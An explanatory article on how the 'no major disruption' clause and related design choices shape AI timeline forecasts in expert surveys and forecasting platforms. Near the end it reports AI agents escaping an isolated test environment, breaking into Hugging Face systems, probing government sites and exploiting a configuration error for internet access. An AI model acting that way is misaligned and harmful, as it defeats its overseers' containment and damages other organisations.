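# "No major disruption" assumptions in AI expert surveys and forecasting questions

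## What does it mean to forecast AGI "assuming no major disruption"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Definitions differ, as do opinions on when such a system will arrive. One way to estimate the date is to ask experts. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom found that their median respondent expected even odds of human-level machines around 2040 to 2050. Much of the later evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, according to the group's *FAQ* (2025).

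AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) on the first page after the welcome. Before giving any date for HLMI, respondents read the disruption clause: "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

Suppose a respondent thinks a great-power war in the 2030s is quite possible, and that it would wreck the supply of chips and set AI back by decades. Under the "no major disruption" clause, she sets that possibility aside and answers for futures in which laboratories stay open and researchers keep working, whether or not she thinks those futures are likely. The page has no examples of a major disruption, so she has to decide for herself what counts as one.

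### The two milestones

Under ESPAI's definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, says the term is meant to capture what people mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI". The definition is stricter than that of an earlier survey, which required only a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. An HLMI forecast is therefore about a demanding version of AGI, and someone with a looser version in mind could reasonably give an earlier date.

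The other milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents first give forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and finally give a forecast for all occupations together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is odd because both pages include the reminder "Think feasibility, not adoption".

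Only the HLMI page has the disruption clause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. In the newest round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, those dates were 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. The missing clause is one of several candidate explanations for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, and nobody has established which is right.

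### From probabilities to a median year

A timeline forecast is a series of probabilities, one for each future year, that the milestone has arrived by then. Plotted against time they make a cumulative curve. It can rise or stay flat but it cannot fall, since anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. (Some respondents slip on this. In the 2023 survey Grace and colleagues threw out 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities went down as the years went on.)

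Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, printed such a curve as a table. These are some of the values from their 2019 survey of machine learning researchers:

| Year | Probability that human-level machine intelligence has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.0% |
| 2040 | 18.1% |
| 2050 | 34.2% |
| 2060 | 49.7% |
| 2070 | 62.9% |
| 2080 | 73.4% |

The curve reaches 50% at about 2060. This is the median year, by which the forecast gives the milestone an even chance of having arrived. Quoting only the median leaves out a spread of several decades on either side. The same forecast gives roughly a one-in-three chance of arrival by 2050 and does not reach 90% until 2107.

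ESPAI builds its curve from only three points per person. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half estimate the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a gamma curve, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, to each person's three points. They then average the probabilities from all the individual curves for each calendar year. In the 2023 survey, the averaged HLMI curve for 1,714 people passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

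People who filled in years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and people who filled in probabilities reached it after 34. The headline figure of 24 years combines the two. Both formats included the clause, yet changing the format moved the median by 17 years, so a shift of two or three years may not be meaningful.

A gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, which fits poorly with the view that HLMI may never come. In 2023 the analysts entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, reported that the results were insensitive to the value chosen. This workaround is reasonable for a forecast about this century. But someone who thinks AI research could be permanently derailed would expect the curve to level off below 100%, and if it levels off below 50%, the forecast has no median year.

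### Why AGI might be missing in a given year

If HLMI does not exist in 2060, the technology may simply have been hard to develop. This ordinary difficulty includes mundane problems as well as deep ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

Another possibility is a derailment, an event outside ordinary technical difficulty that stops AI progress or delays it for a long time. Wars and pandemics are the obvious cases. A legal ban also counts because it comes from outside the laboratory that has to obey it, even though a legislature chose it.

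The people who could build HLMI might also decide not to. This sounds less far-fetched than it used to. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing down. Slowing down is much milder than refusing to build HLMI, but a large enough slowdown would also delay its arrival.

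The disruption clause takes out derailments, or at least the major ones that hit science. It leaves technical difficulty in, as it must, since without difficulty there would be nothing to forecast. Choice is the awkward case. "Think feasibility, not adoption" tells HLMI respondents to disregard whether employers would use the machines, but the question that follows is about HLMI existing, and a machine that everyone has declined to build does not exist. The 2022 questionnaire handles this differently from page to page:

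| Question | Derailments | A decision not to build |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Respondents set them aside | No explicit instruction |
| FAOL | No instruction | Respondents judge whether people could build the machines |
| Single tasks, such as folding laundry | No instruction | Respondents ignore whether a leading lab would choose to do it |

Even the task wording sets aside only a lab's final decision whether to build a system for the task. It counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year. If the whole field had given up research a decade earlier, no lab would be within a year of anything difficult, so that decision would still affect the date.

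A respondent who expects a voluntary slowdown could perhaps consider it a "major negative disruption" and leave it out of her forecast. She could equally well consider it good news and include it. AI Impacts had test respondents talk aloud about what the questions meant to them, which is the right way to find out, but the *FAQ* doesn't report how they interpreted this sentence.

### The same person, two median years

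A forecast under the clause is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability that the milestone arrives by a date, given that a stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast is the probability that it arrives by that date, taking into account that progress might be derailed.

Adding a condition can change a forecast a lot even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with unusual forecasting skill, put the chance at 8%. For scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, they put it at 18%. The condition here is an accelerant, something outside the ordinary course of research that brings milestones sooner, such as AI systems doing AI research or a government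 crash programme. The word "negative" in the disruption clause does not entirely settle whether the clause excludes accelerants as well as derailments.

For derailments, an invented example is enough to show the effect. A researcher pictures 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them a derailment strikes early and HLMI does not arrive this century. (A hazard rate, meaning the chance per year of an event that has not happened yet, of just 1% adds up to about 18% over twenty years, so 20 in 100 is not an extravagant guess.) In the other 80 futures research carries on, and HLMI turns up at various dates:

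| Year | Futures with HLMI | Share of the 80 without a derailment | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| 2045 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| 2055 | 50 | 62.5% | 50% |

She would answer 2045 on a survey with the disruption clause, but 2055 if a colleague asked when she really expects HLMI. Both answers honestly reflect the same beliefs. The ten-year gap comes from numbers made up for this example, and a steeper curve would shrink it. If she had put 60 futures in the derailed pile instead of 20, HLMI would arrive in at most 40 of the 100, so she would have no unconditional median year.

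### An instruction or a rule

A condition like this can become part of a published date in two different ways. ESPAI states it as an assumption in the question. This works only if respondents notice the sentence, imagine the futures that satisfy it, and base their answers on those alone. Nobody can check whether they did this, and they face no penalty if they didn't.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which score people's predictions once the outcome is clear, have another way to handle disruption. Each question has resolution rules that define what counts as an answer, and these can specify what happens if a catastrophe comes before AGI. The platform might keep the question open, resolve it as "no", or annul it. Annulling a question closes it without a yes, a no or a date, so no forecast on it is scored. Platforms may also label such a question "ambiguous" or "N/A".

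A rule of this kind can make a forecast conditional even when the question states no condition. If the researcher with her 100 futures forecasts on a platform that annuls the question after a derailment, her forecast isn't scored in 20 of them. Only the other 80 can affect her score, so if she wants a good one she should enter 2045. If the platform instead treats a derailment as "HLMI did not arrive", all 100 futures count and she should enter 2055. Real forecasters may not follow these incentives, because they may not have read the fine print or may not care much about a score that is decades away.

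Grace and colleagues discuss a Metaculus median year for AGI (2031, as of 2025) alongside their own survey's date of 2047 for HLMI. The 16-year gap may come partly from the different definitions and partly from the different respondents. How much of it comes from the treatment of disruptions depends on both Metaculus's rule and the survey's clause.

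## Which surveys use the clause, and where did it come from?

The disruption clause is older than ESPAI. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put it into a questionnaire in 2012. Bostrom had used a different condition in a 2011 survey with Anders Sandberg. AI Impacts later adopted the 2012 sentence and seems to have kept it in every round of ESPAI.

At least one earlier poll had no such condition. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked their audience how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The question, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, includes no assumption about catastrophes or the continuation of science. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Some who chose "never" may have been thinking of a war or a collapse, while others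 presumably thought the task impossible, and a condition in the question would have helped to separate them.

### Two wordings

Sandberg and Bostrom handed out paper forms at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. They began their question with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of 41%, and the median answer for a 50% chance was 2050.

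Müller and Bostrom asked for the same three years, but told people to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They describe the 2011 question as quite similar to theirs, and it is, but their condition excludes more futures. For example, a regional war could destroy a large share of the world's chip factories and delay AI research by ten years. That would not be a global catastrophe, and it would slow progress without halting it, so a careful respondent in 2011 would have included the possibility in her forecast. In 2012 she would probably have excluded it. A forecast made under the newer condition should therefore be the same or earlier.

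The median was earlier, at 2040, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the wording, because Müller and Bostrom also polled different people and used their own definition of the milestone. Neither survey tested both conditions on the same respondents.

Müller and Bostrom give no reason for the disruption clause, though they explain many of their other choices. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the survey to a particular camp. They opened with a question about research approaches so that people would think about what HLMI involves before naming a date, and they stopped at four main questions to get more replies. They wanted answers comparable with earlier polls, which may be why they kept some kind of condition, but that doesn't explain the new wording. Bostrom co-wrote both versions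 and Sandberg helped to formulate the second, so the change was presumably deliberate.

One possible justification for the clause is that AI researchers know about AI but have no special knowledge of wars or pandemics. A survey designer could therefore reasonably ask them about the technology alone and get the probability of a major disruption from someone else. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents might lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI", but they are discussing the limits of expert forecasts in general and do not connect this point with the clause.

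### How ESPAI took over the sentence

The 2016 ESPAI team consulted all the available earlier surveys of AI experts, adopted a stricter version of Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, and thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, does not print the disruption clause, so someone who reads only the paper would take its main result, a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, for an unconditional forecast.

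There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that the 2016 questionnaire had the clause. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions are identical to those of 2022 and 2016. Grace and colleagues also mention the clause as a possible reason why HLMI dates were so much earlier than FAOL dates in all three rounds. That explanation would make little sense for 2016 if the clause had not been there.

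The clause appears in the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published, and Grace and colleagues quote it for 2023. AI Impacts' newest results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio reports their HLMI date without mentioning a condition. AI Impacts says in its methodology FAQ that the other rounds are very similar to the 2023 survey. The clause was therefore probably unchanged in 2024, but this is an inference from that general description.

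| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Condition on the question | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 35 conference participants | "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 answers from four groups | "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Very probably the same as in 2012–13 (indirect evidence) | 2061 |
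| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | Same as in 2012–13 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,714 count towards the HLMI forecast | Same as in 2012–13 | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Probably the same as in 2012–13 (inferred) | 2042 |

AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059. Grace and colleagues got 2060 from the same survey after small changes to the code and the data cleaning, and both figures are still cited.

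If the clause stayed the same throughout ESPAI, a change of wording cannot have caused the fall from 2061 to 2042. But the same clause can exclude more expected delay in one survey than in another. If researchers in 2024 considered a great-power war twice as likely as researchers did in 2016, the clause would have excluded more delay from the 2024 forecast, and the unconditional median year would have fallen by less than the published one. ESPAI's HLMI question cannot show whether this happened, because it doesn't cover the likelihood of a disruption.

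The computer scientist Toby Walsh ran a survey in 2017 that is often compared with these. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes his HLMI question as "almost identical" to ESPAI's and gives his 50% dates as 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. This description doesn't establish whether Walsh attached a condition, because the paper omits ESPAI's own condition. The same passage gives a 50% date of 2057 for ESPAI's respondents, four years earlier than the main forecast implies.

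### Who answered

The date of 2040 owes a lot to whom Müller and Bostrom invited. They approached 549 people in four groups:

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
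| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

Three of the four groups had a median year between 2048 and 2050. The fourth group, which supplied 72 of the 170 answers, had a median eight to ten years earlier, the same as the overall median. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. Such people may well have thought harder about the question than anyone else, but they are also more likely than most to expect success. The gap between their median and those of the other groups is as large as the effect of derailments in the invented example of the 100 futures.

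ESPAI replaced hand-picked groups with authors from chosen publication venues. For the 2016 survey, the team contacted every author it could find from two 2015 machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. It offered payment and left the survey's subject out of the invitation. Of the 1,634 people it reached, 21% responded. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded the pool to six publication venues, and 15% of the people it contacted took part. According to Portfolio, the 2024 invitation went to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After the analysts removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

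This is a much better design than polling conference rooms, though the mix of respondents can still shift the date. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. By 2023, the Asian group's forecast was only 11 years earlier than that of the other regions combined. Portfolio also cites a warning from AI Impacts that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents. Leaders of these companies expect faster progress than the typical expert does. If their research staff share that view, a sample that included more of them would have given a date earlier than 2042.

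Question format also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked people only to name years for fixed probabilities. ESPAI mixes that format with questions asking for probabilities at fixed dates, which tend to produce later forecasts. The 2016 team found no clear guidance on which format is more accurate and averaged the two. The difference in format probably explains some of the 21-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the first ESPAI's 2061, and ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI explains some of it too. The clause seems to have been the same in both surveys.

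### What happened to "never"

Some respondents who set derailments aside may still think that HLMI will never exist, perhaps because they consider it technically out of reach. For these respondents, Müller and Bostrom put a box marked "never" next to each of the three probabilities.

A person who ticked "never" at the 90% mark gives HLMI less than a 90% chance of arriving by any date, but might still put the chance at 85%. Two people ticked "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

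Two steps therefore removed the possibility of HLMI never arriving from the published dates. The clause excluded futures in which something stops science, and the calculation then excluded people who doubted HLMI would arrive even if science continued. Calculating a mean required leaving out "never" answers because they have no numerical value, but a median can include them if "never" is ranked later than every year.

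Counting gives a rough idea of the effect, assuming that all 170 people answered and that the published medians also leave out "never". At the 50% mark, 163 people named a year, so the median is the 82nd answer in order of date. Adding the seven "never" answers at the end moves the median to between the 85th and 86th, which is unlikely to change the year much. At the 90% mark, only 142 people named a year, so the median falls between the 71st and 72nd answers. Adding the 28 "never" answers moves it fourteen places later. The first 71 answers are only about 42% of all 170, so the full group's median would be later than the published 2075 unless many people picked that same year.

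Some sceptics seem not to have ticked the "never" boxes. In the opening question about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believes that should give HLMI less than a 10% chance by any date, yet only two people ticked "never" at the 10% mark. Some respondents must have read one of the questions in a way its designers did not intend.

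Other sceptics did not answer the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To check whether non-respondents expected HLMI later, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by e-mail, and three responded. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference expected it decades later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but three people are too few to show much either way.

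For the questions about consequences, respondents must make a stronger assumption, that HLMI will exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom's often-quoted figure, a chance of about one in three that the outcome is bad or extremely bad, is therefore conditional on HLMI arriving. The 2022 ESPAI questionnaire includes the same assumption in its questions about an intelligence explosion and the long-run effects of HLMI.

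### How a gamma curve handles a doubter

The HLMI page in ESPAI's 2022 questionnaire has no "never" box, only spaces for numbers. The gamma curve that the analysts fit to those numbers has this formula:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫ x^(k−1) · e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ

Here F(t) is the probability that HLMI exists t years after the survey. k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that scales the curve so that it approaches 1. Least-squares fitting finds the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers. No choice of k and θ makes the curve level off below 1, at 0.6 for example.

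A respondent might write 20 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance, and "never" for 90%. The 2023 analysis would convert "never" to 100,000,000 years. Any gamma curve that fits her first two answers is practically at 100% by then, so it misses her third answer by ten percentage points. It would miss by the same ten points if the analysts had entered a billion years instead, which helps to explain why the choice of number made so little difference. The best-fitting curve goes through her first two answers and reaches 90% after about 100 years, even though she said it would never reach 90%.

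Someone who gets the other format can only say "never" by writing 0%. A researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40, but believe that the total will never exceed 40% because of some obstacle the field can't get past. Nobody asks her about anything beyond 40 years. Her three answers are almost identical to those of someone who expects a constant 10% chance every decade forever, so the fitted curve reaches 50% after about 67 years, even though she believes the probability will never reach 50% and therefore has no median year.

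Grace and colleagues could not have solved this with a better formula. A ceiling would add a third unknown, and three answers per person are too few to estimate three unknowns and still check the fit. Asking respondents one more question, about the chance that HLMI ever exists, would give the ceiling directly.

This probably doesn't distort the headline date of 2047 very much. That date was 24 years away at the time of the survey, so in the fixed-dates format it falls between the 20-year and 40-year answers, which constrain the curves there. Dates further out, such as the year in which the HLMI forecast reaches 90%, depend more on the assumed shape. The same is true of the FAOL date of 2116, because the longest period in the corresponding FAOL question is 50 years.

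### Turning many forecasts into one date

A survey with a thousand curves still needs a way to combine them, and the choice of method can change the result by decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer for the 50% mark was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean by decades while hardly affecting the median.

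ESPAI uses neither, because it averages probabilities rather than years. Here are three invented researchers, whose own median years are 2035, 2045 and 2110:

| Year | First researcher | Second researcher | Third researcher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 26% |
| 2045 | 70% | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| 2055 | 82% | 68% | 15% | 55% |

The median of their three years is 2045 and the mean is 2063. The averaged probability reaches 50% in about 2051. Each of these years is a legitimate summary and could appear in a headline as the year by which "experts" give HLMI a 50% chance.

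Averaging probabilities has the advantage of counting sceptics without letting them dominate the result. Suppose a tenth of respondents give HLMI practically no chance this century, and their fitted curves stay near zero. The other nine-tenths must then average about 56% before the combined forecast reaches 50%. Under Müller and Bostrom's method, those sceptics could have ticked "never" three times and been excluded from the result. However, ESPAI's fitting still erases the milder doubt of respondents whose curves should level off at 60% or 80%.

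These choices are open to argument, and Tom Adamczewski examined them in a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024). AI Impacts also provides open-source code with the 2023 results. Other researchers can use it to try a different curve or averaging method, but not to recover the disruptions that respondents set aside before giving a number.

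## What counts as a "major negative disruption"?

On the HLMI page of AI Impacts' questionnaire, respondents must interpret the disruption clause for themselves. They can comment on their interpretation in an optional box below the question, which suggests that the designers expected interpretations to differ.

### What the words leave open

"Human scientific activity" could mean science as a whole, or only the part of it that leads to HLMI. A law that banned large AI training runs everywhere but left physics, medicine and the rest of computer science alone would leave science as a whole almost unaffected, so a respondent who takes the words literally should allow for such a law in her forecast. But because the question is about HLMI, she might reasonably think that AI research is the activity that matters, in which case the law would be about as major a disruption as possible.

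"Activity" is also different from progress. If the supply of new chips stopped, thousands of researchers would keep writing papers using the machines they already had, but they would probably make less progress. Grace and colleagues use both ideas, quoting the clause as it stands and then, a few lines later, referring to "major disruption to scientific progress". The abstract of their journal version has only "If science continues undisrupted", with no threshold for how bad a disruption must be.

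"Major" has no specified size or duration. This ambiguity doesn't affect answers when an event would delay HLMI by only a month, because respondents answer in years or in probabilities at ten-year and twenty-year intervals. It matters for events that would delay the field by two, five or ten years.

"Negative" could mean bad for science or bad for people. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. "Somewhat slower" got 29.9% of the answers and "much slower" 4.8%, while 38.4% chose faster progress. So if "negative" means bad for humanity, about a third of researchers might not call a mild slowdown negative. But a mild slowdown is hardly "major", and few respondents chose "much slower".

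### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the clause excludes only civilisation-scale catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. On a broad reading, it excludes anything that stops AI research for years. The history of the wording is some evidence against the narrow reading, because Bostrom's survey from the year before used the phrase "global catastrophe" and the 2012 clause dropped it.

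The table applies both readings to some hard cases. "Include" means the respondent's forecast accounts for the possibility and any delay it would cause.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic like COVID-19 | Include | Include, if AI research carries on |
| A war over Taiwan that cuts chip supply | Include, unless it grows into a wider catastrophe | Set aside if research stalls for years |
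| A collapse of AI funding | Include | Set aside if research stalls for years |
| Export controls on chips | Include | Usually include |
| A laboratory halting its own training for weeks | Include | Include |
| An international pause lasting years | Include | Set aside |
| A disaster caused by AI before HLMI | Set aside if civilisation-scale | Set aside if research stops for years |

Whether COVID-19 counts as a major disruption depends on which science the respondent has in mind. In 2020 many biologists lost access to their laboratories, whereas most AI researchers needed only a computer and a connection to a data centre. OpenAI published GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, in May, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein structure prediction contest in November. Two prominent successes don't measure the field's total output, but the pandemic was arguably a major disruption to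 science in general and a minor one to AI. The median ESPAI forecast for HLMI didn't move later either, going from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, though unexpected technical progress could have hidden a delay.

A war over Taiwan would disrupt AI research more than most sciences, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, so research would slow down rather than stop, but it is hard to say by how much. ESPAI has asked respondents to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over a past period instead of 20. In 2023, they thought this would have reduced progress more than halving any of the other inputs in the survey: researchers' effort, work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms. But that scenario is far milder than a blockade, because chips are still getting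 cheaper. Grace and colleagues also took the suspiciously high number of 0% and 100% answers as a sign that some people had misunderstood the question.

The funding version of that question gives the example of an average laboratory receiving $10 million a year instead of $20 million. Respondents thought such a cut would have reduced progress substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that halving funding for a decade loses 30% of the decade's progress. The field then ends the decade three years behind, and needs a little over four more years at the slower pace to get to where it would otherwise have been by then. Most people would call that a major setback, even though progress never stopped.

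Whether a funding collapse counts as a major negative disruption may depend as much on its cause as on its size. If investors leave because AI systems have stopped improving, the collapse is a symptom of ordinary technical difficulty, which the "no major disruption" clause doesn't exclude from the forecast. If they leave because of a banking crisis unrelated to AI, the collapse looks much more like a major disruption. A respondent imagining a crash in the 2030s can't easily separate the two causes, and one could set off the other.

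Chip export controls hurt the country that can't buy the chips, but its rivals may see the controls as an advantage. HLMI exists as soon as anyone builds it, so holding back a country that is behind has little effect on the date unless its researchers would have overtaken the leaders or helped them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so respondents to the 2023 survey would naturally have imagined the controls continuing.

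Many researchers take the possibility of an AI-caused disaster seriously. Portfolio reports that the median respondent in the 2024 survey gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That question also covers AI systems that fall short of HLMI. Both readings set aside a disaster on this scale, but there are two ways to do so. Suppose a researcher pictures 50 futures with fast progress, where HLMI is due in 2035, and 50 with slow progress, where it is due in 2055. In 30 of the fast futures, an AI-caused disaster ends research before HLMI arrives.

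A strict conditional forecast discards those 30 futures. Of the 70 that remain, only 20 have HLMI by 2035, so the median year is 2055. But a respondent might keep all 100 futures and imagine that the disasters don't happen. Half of the 100 then have HLMI in 2035, so she answers 2035. The two methods differ by twenty years because the disasters happen only in futures with fast progress. If the disruption were a war that was equally likely in fast and slow futures, both methods would give the same date.

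Smaller AI incidents can slow research because of how people react to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that about 700 agents took part. The reaction at OpenAI stopped some research for a while, though the break-in itself had not.

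### Laboratories that stop themselves

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. By late September, the company had paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI later said that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it used teams of agents to test its own defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

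Anthropic was next, though no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with safety progress by January.

None of these pauses is long enough to count as a major disruption under either reading. The 2042 date was about 18 years away when respondents made their forecasts. Eleven days is less than 0.2% of that time, and six weeks is about 0.6%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), citing the notes to Amodei's essay, reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, so even six weeks overstates the loss.

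Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Such small gaps are a good reason to think Anthropic could lose its place in the race, but they also suggest that the delay would have little effect on the date of HLMI. If the leading company gave up and a rival three months behind kept up its pace, HLMI would arrive only about three months late.

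Some critics doubt that the delay is significant even for Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter piece, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic kept releasing new Claude models in the meantime. The piece concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. The schedule probably did slip, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

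Pauses could still add up. OpenAI expects to need more of them as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. If the whole field lost six weeks a year for 18 years, it would lose about two years in total. A respondent might count that total as a major disruption even if no single pause would qualify.

### Bans, agreements and slowdowns

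A pause that bound every leading laboratory could delay HLMI far more, because no rival could continue. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree to cap their models' capability at a shared level until they can better monitor the models' behaviour. According to Exame, no companies have agreed to this. Developers would first have to agree on how to measure capability. One candidate is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but each laboratory uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score.

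Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he has called for laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, WPXI reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits might barely affect the HLMI date, because a ceiling above human level would still allow a machine that does every task better than a human worker.

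Should a respondent set aside the possibility that one of the stricter proposals becomes a binding international rule and keeps AI below HLMI for ten years? The argument for doing so is that a legal order can stop research as effectively as a war can, and that "negative" most naturally describes the effect on scientific activity, regardless of any benefit to everyone else. Governments would also be the ones making the rule, and AI researchers have no special insight into what governments will do.

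On the other hand, "disruption" suggests that something has broken down. A planned pause, with agreed conditions for ending it, looks more like management. Drug companies must run clinical trials before selling a medicine, and few people would call the trials a disruption of medical science. Scientific activity would also continue during the pause. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. If some of that work has to happen before anyone can build a reliable HLMI, the time spent on it isn't entirely lost.

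Voluntary restraint is harder still to classify, because nothing from outside interrupts the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement but adds that "Progress will still seem fast". That is a change in the speed of research, which any AI forecast has to estimate anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices. If such choices are a normal part of building AI, forecasters ought to include them. Researchers may have some expertise here, since they know how their colleagues feel about slowing down.

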